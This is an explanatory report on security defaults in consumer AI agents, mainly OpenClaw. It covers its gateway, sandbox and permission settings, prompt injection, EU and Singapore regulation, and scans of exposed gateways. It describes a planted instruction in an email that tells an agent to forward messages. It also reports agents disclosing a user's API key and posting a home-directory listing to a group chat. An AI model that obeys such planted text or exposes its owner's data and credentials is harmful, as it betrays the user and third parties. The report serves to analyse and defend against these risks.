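# Secure defaults and ease of use in consumer AI agents, and whether later versions can fix the trade-off

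## What is a consumer AI agent, and what would make it secure by default?

A consumer AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for an ordinary person, using that person's files and accounts. For example, an agent can search the mailbox for an old receipt, read it and send the answer to whoever asked, rather than just explain how to find the receipt, as a chatbot would. It acts through tools, which are programs that search email, open a web page, write a file or run commands in a shell (the text interface to a computer's operating system). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

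These products spread quickly in 2026, and so did a complaint about them. An attacker would want the same access that makes an agent useful, and critics argue that a product people can install in minutes tends to come with that access already turned on. A product's defaults, meaning the settings that apply if the user changes nothing, largely determine whether the critics are right and whether a later version can fix a product that shipped that way.

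### One request, step by step

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers. When its team released version 2.0 in August 2026, they gave an example of how it could be used. A user's brother texts to ask which iPad she bought for their father. She tells the agent that her brother has just messaged, and asks it to find the answer and send it to him, so she doesn't have to search her email for the receipt.

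Her instruction first reaches the gateway, the process that receives messages and passes them to the agent and its tools. She may have typed it into a chat app, so the gateway has to check that the sender is allowed to command the agent, for instance against a list of approved accounts. Then the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, puts together a text for the model to read. According to Pirch and colleagues, this text contains standing instructions, notes from the agent's memory, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and skills, and the new request. The model can only produce text, so it returns a structured call to a tool, here a search of the mailbox for "iPad receipt", and the runtime runs it.

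To search the mailbox, the agent's tools need a login stored somewhere they can use it. OpenClaw keeps most of its logins for chat apps and model providers in files under one folder in the user's home directory, along with full transcripts of past sessions. Any program with access to that folder can read them, usually including an agent with an unrestricted shell.

The search result comes back as text, which the runtime appends to the list that holds the user's request. The model runs again on the longer list and returns a call to the messaging tool, with the brother as recipient and the name of the iPad in the message. Depending on the settings, the runtime may stop and show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. Otherwise, the runtime sends the message. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete or the loop reaches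 a maximum number of steps, and the gateway delivers a confirmation.

Most of the security problems arise when the email is added to the list. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text into her mailbox. Suppose the search also turns up an advertisement for iPads, with an instruction in white type to forward the last ten messages to another address. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction although the user did not give it. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, trace it to agents that take outside content into their working context without properly separating untrusted data from legitimate instructions. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called it "an industry-wide unsolved problem" in a January post that *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) reproduces.

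A skill is an add-on, often written by a third party, that gives the agent new instructions or tools. For example, a skill might tell the agent how to file receipts from a particular shop. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills. They note that a skill mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses which tools to call at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. Some skills also include their own programs.

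A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network addresses and programs an agent can reach. Agents also carry written guidance from their developers, which tells the model to ignore suspicious instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override this guidance, because only the model applies it. They compare the setup to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the part that grants or refuses each request regardless of what the user wants. A sandbox can block the forwarding of ten emails even after the model has called for it.

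### Least privilege and trust boundaries

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. To answer the brother, the agent has to search the mail, read his question and send one reply to one person. It doesn't need to delete anything, run shell commands, open the folder with the tax returns or write to strangers. An agent confined in this way could still send the wrong answer, and a planted instruction might get it to send the brother something private, but it could not mail the contents of the inbox to the advertiser. These limits are hard to set in advance for a general assistant, because nobody knows what the user will ask it to do next.

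A trust boundary is the line beyond which a system stops assuming that people, programs or data are trustworthy. OpenClaw's maintainers draw theirs around a single trusted operator for each gateway. Anyone who can edit the configuration on the machine counts as that operator, and the maintainers tell users to treat skill folders as trusted code. If several people can message the agent, they all share its powers. In a company chat where everyone can message the bot, for example, any employee can get it to run any command its policy permits. The maintainers acknowledge that the software does not isolate hostile users from each other.

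That security model is coherent for one person on one laptop, but it doesn't cover the advertisement, whose sender neither asked for nor needed the gateway's permission to command the agent. The brother is in a similar position. OpenClaw's settings distinguish between who may trigger the agent and whose words reach the language model, and in May 2026 the default let through quoted replies and thread history from senders who were not on the approved list.

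### What "secure by default" adds

*Overview* (2023) describes a product as secure by default if it resists prevalent attacks "out of the box", at no added charge and with no further steps by the user. The product should also make customers acutely aware that moving away from the safe settings raises their risk. *Overview* is part of a joint guide for software makers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries, and the guide expressly covers AI systems.

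Being secure by default is a stronger property than being securable by an expert. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation included a block of settings under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds". It restricted the gateway to loopback (a network address reachable only from the same machine), required a long random token from anything that connects, and switched off the shell and file tools. Loopback was already the default, but so was letting the agent run commands on a single trusted user's host computer without a permission prompt. The maintainers described that as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." Someone who found and understood the page could have a far more restricted agent within a minute, while everyone else had the default settings.

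CISA and its partners call such pages hardening guides and consider them a poor substitute for safe settings. The guides can be hard to find, they often assume that the reader knows how attackers work, and they leave millions of customers to do the same work. Experts can go well beyond a guide. OpenAI, for example, runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally with sandboxing, automatic review, separate identities for the agents and monitoring. That is good evidence that a company with security engineers can contain these programs, but it has little bearing on the protection a household gets from the default installation.

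A product can be secure by default and still have bugs. The agencies expect well-designed products to keep having vulnerabilities. A sandbox that is on by default may have a flaw that lets an agent out, and code without bugs may ship with unsafe default settings. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 entries for OpenClaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. That count excludes the setting that let commands run without asking, because the maintainers intended it. The maintainers also usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the reporter shows a way past authentication, policy, the sandbox or some other documented boundary. The number of recorded bugs is therefore a poor guide to how secure a product's defaults are. CISA and its partners add that a long list may simply reflect active testing.

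A secure default does not protect people from everything they might do afterwards. The user can still open the gateway to the internet, install a stranger's skill or let the agent send messages unasked. The definition requires that she do so knowingly, and the agencies' model is a car that chimes until the driver buckles up. Because users can turn protections off, a default can be too strict to be useful. With the shell switched off, a mail search that relies on shell commands fails, and a user who only wanted the receipt will look for a way to turn the shell back on. A protection helps very few people if most of them have to disable it before the product does what they installed it for.

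For the iPad request, a secure default might work roughly as follows. Only the owner can command the agent, and other machines cannot reach the gateway. The agent can search and read mail. It can reply to the person the user named without asking, but it must ask permission before messaging anyone else. If it can run shell commands, they run in a sandbox without access to the stored credentials. No third-party skill is installed unless the user adds it. These protections do not depend on the model recognising the advertisement for what it is.

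### Who sets the defaults

When users host the software themselves, as with OpenClaw, the developers choose the defaults, but users can change any of them and even edit the source code. The developers cannot change a copy that is already running, so users get a safer default from them only by installing an update. A third party that packages the software chooses the settings its users start with. For example, the chip maker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw inside a restricted runtime with one command.

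Coding agents on the user's computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, read and edit local files and run shell commands, but a company writes the program, sets its defaults, ships its updates and usually supplies the model. Users can loosen the defaults with allow rules, which are saved settings that let a class of commands run without asking, or with a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts. An employer may fix some settings for its staff. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because they regard the environment, tools and privileges of such agents as more tightly controlled, but they did not test whether this is so.

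Browser and cloud assistants give users the least control. A browser agent clicks through sites where the user is already logged in, and a cloud assistant runs on the vendor's machines with whatever accounts the user connects. The vendor chooses the defaults, decides which settings users can change, and can quickly alter much of the service for everyone.

The categories overlap. Microsoft has built Scout, an agent for businesses, on OpenClaw's technology and added its own controls. The same code can ship with loose settings in one product and strict ones in another, so a claim about defaults has to be about a specific version of a product, as people receive it.

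### OpenClaw as the main case

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project that connected an AI assistant to WhatsApp. It became Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. He recalls on the OpenClaw blog that Anthropic's lawyers politely asked him to reconsider the name. The project was called Moltbot for a few days in January 2026 and has been called OpenClaw since the end of that month.

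In February Steinberger joined OpenAI. He wrote on his site, steipete.me, that he next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use". Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. The foundation opened in July as an American nonprofit, with the project's first full-time staff. According to OpenClaw, the University of Michigan is the largest donor and OpenAI is another major donor. OpenClaw also says that Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI.

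It is hard to establish how many people use the software. On GitHub, where its code is hosted, the project had 100,000 stars by the end of January and more than 360,000 by May, making it the sixth most-starred project there. But starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it. In July the foundation claimed that 4.5 million new "claws", its word for agents, were created every week. One person can create several, and the figure doesn't measure how many were still running a month later. The number of contributors is more certain, with 933 people working on version 2.0, which began as an effort to simplify installation. The project published 106 releases in the 230 days before work on that version slowed the pace, and it has published more since, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*.

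OpenClaw is a good main case because much of its history is public. Anyone can read the code and documentation, look up the reported flaws, and check what a given release changed, which makes it possible to establish what a setting was on a particular date and when it changed. The developers have also written about their own failures. The posts listed on OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page include "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", about two troubled releases in April, and "How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public".

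Outsiders have no comparable record for closed products, and OpenClaw's record cannot substitute for one. Pirch and colleagues think that agents like OpenClaw have the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface of any publicly available agents. A vendor that runs its own servers can force an update on everyone, monitor all its customers for attacks and withdraw a feature within hours, so it might easily have completed a fix that stalled in OpenClaw. It may also have had serious failures that outsiders don't know about. OpenClaw's history is most relevant to closed products where they share a mechanism, such as a model processing a stranger's email in the same stream of text as its owner's request.

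## Why would making an agent easy to use make it insecure by default?

Critics of OpenClaw usually blame its convenience. Marr, in *How OpenClaw's Flawed Design Philosophy Left Organizations Exposed to Active Attacks*, attributes attacks on its users to design choices that put easy deployment ahead of basic protection. Durnas goes further in *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, arguing that the agent is "only useful when it's dangerous", so securing it removes the reason to have it. Marr is an engineer at Intruder and Durnas writes for Aikido. Both companies sell security products and have a commercial interest in alarm, but people without that interest make parts of the same argument.

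Neither writer spells out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. An agent is useful in proportion to its access.
2. Every security control costs the user a setup step, an interruption or a lost function.
3. People adopt a product if it does something for them early on, with little effort.
4. Most people keep the default settings.
5. The vendor gains from adoption, while users bear much of the loss when something goes wrong.

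A vendor who wants users therefore has a reason to ship with access on and controls off (premises 1 to 3). Most users then keep that setup (premise 4), and the vendor has little reason to change it because the damage falls on other people (premise 5). Some premises have better evidence than others, and the first two are too strong as stated.

### Access

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, sees a "fundamental tension" in these systems because more access makes them more fun and interesting but also more dangerous (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, makes the same point in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): "Every tool an agent can access expands both its capability and its exposure." Both are expert judgements, and neither source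 measures how usefulness grows with access.

An agent's usefulness probably doesn't grow in proportion to its access. Access to the tax folder would have added nothing to the answer about the iPad. Broad access helps later, when the user asks for something she hadn't thought of during setup and the agent can just do it. The Forum describes a similar difficulty with what it calls adaptive least privilege, where an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it straight afterwards. A main benefit of agents is handling recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and a permission that expires after each task gets in the way.

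The Forum also reports a rule of thumb for when an agent has too much access. Practitioners call it a "lethal trifecta" when one agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, because an instruction planted in that content can then make the agent send the data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this. For example, limiting an email agent to approved recipients removes most of its ability to communicate with outsiders. The Forum concedes that such limits may make an agent less usable, and leaves deployers to weigh security against usability.

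*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls OpenClaw and similar agents insecure by default because they take in untrusted content, act on their own, accept extensions and run with privileged access, all in a single loop. "By default" here means something like "by nature". If this combination of powers makes an agent dangerous, its settings may matter little. The paper offers a framework and reports no experiment, but its point is fair, because changing a configuration file will not enable a model to tell an advertisement from an instruction.

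However, the first remedies Li and colleagues propose are least privilege and isolation, which a developer can turn on by default. Privileged access, one of their four ingredients, is largely a matter of settings. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a prompt injection that does limited damage in a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Good defaults therefore do much to limit what an attacker gains from prompt injection, even though they won't stop it.

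### The cost of a control

Durnas lists nine steps for hardening OpenClaw, including requiring pairing codes for connections, replacing keys every 90 days, turning off the shell, the browser and web fetching, and running the agent on a separate machine with no sensitive data. She argues that a user who follows these steps ends up with roughly what ChatGPT already offers, but has to host it themselves.

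The controls on her list inconvenience users to very different degrees. Entering a pairing code takes a minute and is done only once, replacing keys has to be done four times a year, and switching off the shell permanently removes a function. Two of her steps are restricting the gateway to the local machine and requiring a token. An installer can do both without asking the user anything, and someone who only uses the agent from that laptop won't notice. So premise 2 is false of some controls. It is most plausible for those that restrict what the user installed the agent to do, such as running commands or sending messages.

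The security measures recommended to careful users add up to a lot of work. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), advice on OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends a dedicated device or cloud machine, separate accounts for the agent, and several agents with narrow jobs instead of one powerful one. It also recommends a proxy that inserts the real credentials into each request, so that the agent never holds them. IMDA wrote partly for companies and doesn't expect every reader to do everything. A household that did would have to set up and maintain all of this even for a small task such as finding a receipt.

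Permission prompts leave all of an agent's functions available but require the user's attention. The Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that some users may ignore prompts or passively click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". When that happens, the prompts make the product less convenient and add little security.

### Early success

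Premise 3 has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. IMDA names OpenClaw's ease of use "out-of-the-box" as a key reason for the agent's popularity. But the features it lists as examples are access to local files, integration with messaging apps, long-term memory and extensibility. These are mostly things the agent can do, and they show little about how long it takes to set up. IMDA may well be right that these features attracted users, but that would support premise 1 more than premise 3.

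OpenClaw's history offers mixed evidence on whether users will tolerate a difficult setup. The project was already popular when its maintainers set out to simplify installation for version 2.0, so early users evidently put up with a harder setup, as people who like tinkering will. But the maintainers' decision to spend a major release on the problem suggests that they expected later users to be less patient, as premise 3 predicts for a mass-market product. To test this properly, researchers could offer similar groups of people the same agent with two different setups and compare how many in each group were still using it a month later.

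A strict default doesn't necessarily prevent adoption. Claude Code became popular among programmers while asking for permission by default, though many of them later loosened that setting.

### The default effect

Premise 4 has the best evidence, though most of it comes from outside computing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its retirement plan. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled them unless they declined. Participation was 86% among people hired in the year after the change, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before it. Most automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Employees could join or leave the plan under both rules, so the large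 gap in participation is hard to explain by anything except the default.

The effect isn't always so large. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Several of the studies found no significant effect, and two found the opposite effect. Defaults were more effective in consumer choices, and when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An agent's default settings seem to meet those conditions, because they come with the product and a new user could reasonably assume that the developers chose them for a reason.

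An agent differs from a pension in that its user notices when a setting is too strict but not when it is too loose. When a strict setting makes a task fail, she has a reason to change it. But an agent that can read every file on the computer answers the iPad question just as well as one that can read only the mailbox, and the difference shows up only in an attack. We should therefore expect people to leave permissive defaults alone far more reliably than strict ones.

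That is the basis of a serious objection to strict defaults. A user whose mail search fails because the default blocks a shell command may turn off the sandbox or switch to bypass mode, and may never turn the protection back on. That would leave her less protected than a moderate default that allowed the search. The strength of this objection depends on what the product offers when it blocks a command. If she can allow that one command in that one folder, a strict default delays her by only a few seconds. If her only other option is to allow everything, the designer has more or less made that choice for her.

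### Who bears the loss

EU legislators accepted a version of premise 5 in the recitals of the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The recitals name two problems that add costs "for users and society": products have widespread vulnerabilities and get patchy security updates, and buyers lack the information to choose secure ones. The second problem helps explain the first. A buyer who can't tell a secure agent from an insecure one won't pay more or wait longer for the secure one, so a vendor who delays release by three months to improve security may gain no sales from it.

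Vendors do bear some of the loss, mostly through their reputations. Durnas assumes that Anthropic could have built something like OpenClaw earlier but held back because it would have been a security disaster. This is a guess about Anthropic's reasoning, but holding back would make sense for a company that sells to businesses and has a reputation to protect.

A free project has no sales to gain, but OpenClaw's popularity still benefited the people behind it. An obscure project seems unlikely to have led to Steinberger's job at OpenAI or to the donor-funded foundation. Durnas also reports that when a researcher told Steinberger about malware in the skill marketplace, he answered that security "isn't really something that he wants to prioritize". The remark is second-hand, and she adds that he later brought in a malware scanner and a security adviser.

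Staffing may be the more important difference. OpenClaw had no full-time staff until July 2026, and IMDA attributes its immaturity to its origins as a hobby project released without extensive security testing. A shortage of people would produce insecure defaults even if nobody had weighed security against growth.

Another objection is that the first users were experimenters who understood the risks. Shea-Blymyer thinks it's good that hobbyists tried such agents first, because everyone can learn from their failures before companies deploy them. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran, whom Goldman also interviewed, advises people to experiment as if they were handling explosives in a chemistry lab. This is a decent defence of a release that stays experimental, but it weakens as the audience grows beyond hobbyists. Shea-Blymyer also doubts that most average users can fully understand the security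 problems, and consent without understanding means little. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, and the brother never agreed to give an experimental program access to his messages.

### The EU's duty to ship a secure default

The Act addresses premise 5 by requiring manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, but consumer products have no such exception. Where automatic security updates make sense, the manufacturer must switch them on by default and offer an easy way to opt out. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

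According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance on the Act, manufacturers may not judge security risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change what the product does. A vendor would therefore have a poor excuse if it told a regulator that it left out prompts because they would have hurt adoption.

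It's much less clear what a secure default is for an agent. The requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the Act has no specific rule on, for example, whether an agent may run shell commands without asking. Browsers and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" are on a list of important products that face stricter assessment. The list does not name general personal agents, so a browser with a built-in agent may be assessed more strictly than a more powerful desktop agent.

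The duty does not apply yet. The Act has been in force since December 2024, but its main obligations start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The EU's law database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a broader simplification of digital rules. The dates were still unchanged in the Commission's notice of 27 July 2026, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, which announces non-binding guidance.

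People who publish free software without making money from it are not placing it on the market, so the manufacturer's duties don't apply to them. Orrick notes that the duties can apply if they charge for the software, use it to make money from other products or services, or demand personal data for reasons unrelated to making the software work securely. Including a donation link doesn't make the duties apply.

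The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act created the category of open-source software steward for organisations that sustain free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw foundation looks like one, since it supports the project's development and Microsoft has built a commercial agent on the technology. From December 2027, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. It does not have to ship a secure default. The Act also exempts stewards from fines for "any infringement", but the exemption's list of paragraphs omits the one with the highest fines, which covers reporting failures among other things. It is therefore unclear whether a steward could be fined under that paragraph.

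Companies that sell the same code as part of a product bear the full duty. If Microsoft supplies Scout as software that customers install, it has to meet the requirements for the whole product and exercise due diligence over the parts that came from OpenClaw. The Act covers software that people run themselves, along with any remote service from the manufacturer that the software needs to work. It usually doesn't cover hosted assistants that run only on the vendor's machines.

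Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are also exempt from the main rules until they undergo a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that raises the security risk. A security update that lowers the risk normally doesn't count, so a vendor can tighten an old default without triggering a new assessment. Agents gain features so quickly that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

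The Act refers to a separate EU directive on product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products regardless of fault. A lack of security updates can trigger that liability. Premise 5 should therefore be considerably weaker by the end of 2027 for agents that companies sell and people install, but it will hold about as well as it does now for a free project like OpenClaw.

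### Singapore's advice to users

Singapore's IMDA published guidance addressing OpenClaw by name on 14 May 2026, about six months after the software's first release, with contributions from other government agencies and companies including Microsoft, Tencent and Grab. IMDA describes OpenClaw's configurations as "permissive by default" and tells users to review and tighten them. It accepts that users face a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but says that taking on the risk "should be an intentional decision", not the result of overlooked defaults.

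That standard is useful because it allows for experimenters who know what they are doing, but not for people who clicked through the installer. Some of the advice is also more specific than anything in the European text. For example, IMDA wants the system to enforce approval requirements, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It also advises individuals to keep the open-source version away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, and suggests that people test their safeguards by asking the agent to do something forbidden.

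IMDA's advice is weak because it relies on users to act. It suggests practices they can consider adopting and asks nothing of OpenClaw's developers. If most people keep the defaults, those who overlooked a permissive setting are also the least likely to read a government case study about it. Advice like this will mostly help companies, which have someone whose job is to read it.

### Three claims that people run together

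Marr and Durnas both say that OpenClaw's defaults were insecure and that convenience was the cause. Durnas also says that convenience requires insecure defaults. Marr evidently disagrees, since he wants developers to build protections into the foundation.

Anyone can determine whether a particular version's defaults were insecure by comparing its code and documentation with the attacks that were possible. The premises above and a critic's summary are not enough to establish this.

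It is harder to show that the pursuit of ease of use caused the insecure defaults. The best evidence is that the maintainers called running commands without a prompt "intentional UX", which comes close to admitting it for that one setting. The small team, the hobby origins and a security model built for a single trusted user would explain other loose defaults just as well. Marr infers from the defaults themselves that the project put ease of use first. The evidence would be stronger if the project had rejected a stricter setting because it added friction, or had tightened one and reversed the change after complaints.

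The strongest claim is that convenience requires insecure defaults, and the five premises don't establish it. They describe pressures on a vendor, who can respond by making the safe setup the easy one. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs a restricted runtime with one command, so a quick installation doesn't need an open runtime, although we can't tell from that alone how much the agent can still do inside the restricted one. The Frontier Model Forum describes other such designs, including directories of vetted tools and a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. The retirement study also supports this view, because most people kept the cautious choice when the company made it the one that took no effort.

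Durnas is right that an agent that may read anything and do anything can't be made safe while prompt injection remains unsolved. But she compares that agent only with one that has every restriction on her list, and a good default would fall somewhere between them. How much usefulness that default would preserve depends on what people ask for. For the question about the iPad, it could be nearly as useful as the unrestricted agent.

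## What did OpenClaw leave open at launch, and what did its users open?

In January 2026, OpenClaw's defaults were fairly strict about who could reach the agent but put very few limits on what it could do. Much of the alarm that winter concerned the gateway's network address, which was one of the stricter defaults on an ordinary computer. Tens of thousands of users loosened that setting themselves, whereas the agent had access to the shell and the user's files by default.

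### The settings in January

The clearest evidence is OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the maintainers' advice to users as it stood on 12 January. The project still went by the name Clawdbot, and its great wave of new users was two weeks away. The maintainers called running an agent with shell access on one's own machine "spicy" and warned that no setup is perfectly secure. Most of the January defaults appear there or in the 22 January edition of OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), the manual page for starting the gateway:

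| Setting | As shipped in January 2026 | What a user had to do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Loopback only, on an ordinary installation | Choose a wider address during setup or when starting the gateway |
| Login from other machines | Required; the gateway refused to listen beyond loopback without one | Set a token or password |
| Trust in local programs | The setup wizard created a token; without one, any program on the machine could connect | Skip the wizard or delete the token to open it; run one command to create a token |
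| Shell commands | Available to the agent | Block the shell tools in the configuration file |
| Sandbox | Off | Edit the configuration file so that tools run in isolated containers |
| Stored logins | Files in a folder in the user's home directory | Restrict the file permissions; a built-in command offered to do this |
| Direct messages from strangers | Ignored until the owner approved a code | Set the policy to "open" and add a wildcard to the list of senders |
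| Announcements on the local network | On | Turn discovery off |
| Third-party skills | The user chose what to install, from a marketplace that did not require code review | Check each skill before installing it |

The rule for direct messages was a good default. When a stranger wrote to the agent, the gateway replied with a short code, which expired after an hour, and ignored the message until the owner approved the sender. The owner had to make two separate changes to let everyone in, which is hard to do by accident. But the rule did not protect against instructions planted in an email or a web page.

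Someone who got past that check could ask for nearly anything. The maintainers say that on the project's first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in the home directory, and it posted the whole list to a group chat. This didn't require a software flaw. In the maintainers' view, most failures happened the same way, with someone messaging the bot and the bot doing what they asked.

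The maintainers had already worked out stricter setups. Their example personal agent had full access and no sandbox, but they also gave settings for a family agent that could only read files inside a sandbox, and for a public agent with no file or shell tools. Users had to know about the sandbox setting, but turning it on took little work. Auth0, which sells login software, put this step first in a security checklist and described it as changing a couple of lines.

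It is less certain whether the agent asked before running a command. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a comparison of outside security claims with OpenClaw's code in early February, lists human confirmation as the default. It cites particular lines of code for most of its other points, but none for this one. The maintainers' January advice doesn't mention a confirmation step, and by May they were defending the absence of a prompt as intentional. The agent therefore probably ran its owner's commands without asking in January too.

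Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that OpenClaw often stored the keys to the user's other services in unencrypted files. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz tested for the security-rating company Bitsight whether his own installation would reveal them. He asked the agent for the configuration file, and the part it returned did not contain his Anthropic key. When he tried again, the agent searched configuration files and environment variables until it found the key.

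Trusting local programs caused problems almost at once. On 12 January the maintainers stated in the manual that, without a token, any program on the machine could connect to the gateway and rewrite its settings. Version 2026.1.20 fixed a flaw in this documented behaviour, now listed as CVE-2026-25593, that let a local program use the same settings call to run commands without logging in.

### Did the gateway listen to the whole internet?

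The best-known claim about OpenClaw's defaults comes from *Beyond the Hype*, which the security-rating company SecurityScorecard published on 9 February. *Beyond the Hype* says OpenClaw listened "out of the box" on 0.0.0.0, an address that stands for all of a machine's network connections, including any that faces the internet. Techzine repeated the claim. If it were right, people who installed OpenClaw on a server with a public address would have exposed it to the internet without choosing to.

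The claim was wrong for ordinary installations. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026) had documented by 9 January that the gateway would not listen beyond loopback without a login. The February code comparison quotes the code in version 2026.2.6-3 that selects loopback when the user gives no address and stops the gateway from starting on a wider address without a token or password. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, an internet-scanning company with no stake in the project, also gives loopback as the default.

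The claim was largely right for Docker. Docker runs a program in a container, a closed-off environment with its own loopback address. A gateway that listened only on that address would be unreachable even from a browser on the same computer. OpenClaw therefore sets the wider address in its Docker setup script, and the February code comparison found the same default in the project's Docker files. Whether a stranger can then connect depends on the computer's network. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, but a rented server may have a public address and no firewall.

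SecurityScorecard seems to have mistaken the Docker default for the default on all installations. The current version of OpenClaw's *Security* correctly distinguishes regular installations, which default to loopback, from container images, which default to an exposed address. The dated evidence starts on 9 January, so it does not establish how the first releases in November and December behaved.

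OpenClaw also had two smaller defects. Until 26 January, the startup check tested which login method the user had selected but not whether a token or password existed, so it may have accepted an incomplete configuration. GCVE, a vulnerability database, also records that a separate component for controlling the Chrome browser could listen on every network connection in some versions between January and February. That required an optional browser extension and an unusual setting, and it cannot account for tens of thousands of exposed gateways.

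### How a local gateway ended up online

Many people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and a gateway on loopback doesn't allow that. The maintainers recommended an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that carries traffic to the local address without opening it to others. Cruz found that people more often rented a cheap cloud server and put the control panel, the web page for managing the agent, directly on the internet. Influencers recommended the same setup, some while warning viewers that the agent had no guardrails.

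Cruz followed the steps such a user would take. Setup offered a choice of addresses, and he picked the one that listens on all networks. The control panel then refused his browser because the connection was not encrypted. The error message suggested a secure alternative but also named a setting that would allow the insecure connection. After he changed that setting, the gateway asked for a token or password and accepted the single letter "a".

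That user still has a login page. The outcome was worse with a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to a program on the same machine. The gateway still listened only on loopback, as shipped, but every visitor's connection now appeared to come from a local program. If the owner had set no token, the gateway accepted them all, and a stranger could use the agent with whatever shell access and logins it had.

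Listening only on loopback and trusting local programs are each defensible on a laptop. The combination fails as soon as something such as a proxy forwards outside traffic to the gateway, and the gateway in those versions could not detect the forwarding. SecurityScorecard still recommends a proxy, provided it requires its own login.

The installer showed a prominent warning, and Steinberger wrote publicly, "Most non-techies should not install this." Cruz thinks most people clicked through the installer's warning, though he did not measure this. A general warning at installation also falls short of the recommendations in the joint guide from CISA and its partners. Someone who sets up a proxy a week later needs to know that this step removes the login, but the software gave no notice of this.

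### How many gateways were exposed?

Several security companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw as its popularity grew rapidly. A scanner connects to a very large number of internet addresses and looks for a recognisable sign, such as the title of the control panel's page or the icon in its browser tab. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) was among the earliest of these surveys, and the others followed within two weeks.

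| Scan | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 26–28 January | Control panels that loaded over the web | 635 |
| Censys | Up to 31 January | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | About 1,000, rising to 21,639 in under a week |
| Cruz | 27 January–8 February | Different instances on OpenClaw's usual port, added up over daily scans | More than 30,000 |
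| SecurityScorecard | 24 hours of scanning, published 9 February | Matches for the panel's icon | 40,214 |

The number of instances did grow. Cruz ran the same scan every day and found 177% more instances on 28 January than on 27 January, just after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked. But the four results can't be read as a single trend, because the researchers counted different things. Censys searched for the two older names and would have missed panels that already carried the name OpenClaw. Cruz's total includes any server that appeared at least once in two weeks, so the number online at any moment may have been far below 30,000.

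SecurityScorecard's figures are the hardest to use. On the day of publication, SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported 28,663 unique addresses, 12,812 of them vulnerable. SecurityScorecard's own page now gives 42,900 and 15,200, along with 40,214 instances, 23,505 control panels and 4,574 unique addresses left after removing duplicates. The company updates its dashboard every 15 minutes, which explains why the totals change. It doesn't explain why the breakdown of those 4,574 addresses by hosting company adds up to more than 7,000, so the company must have counted some addresses more than once.

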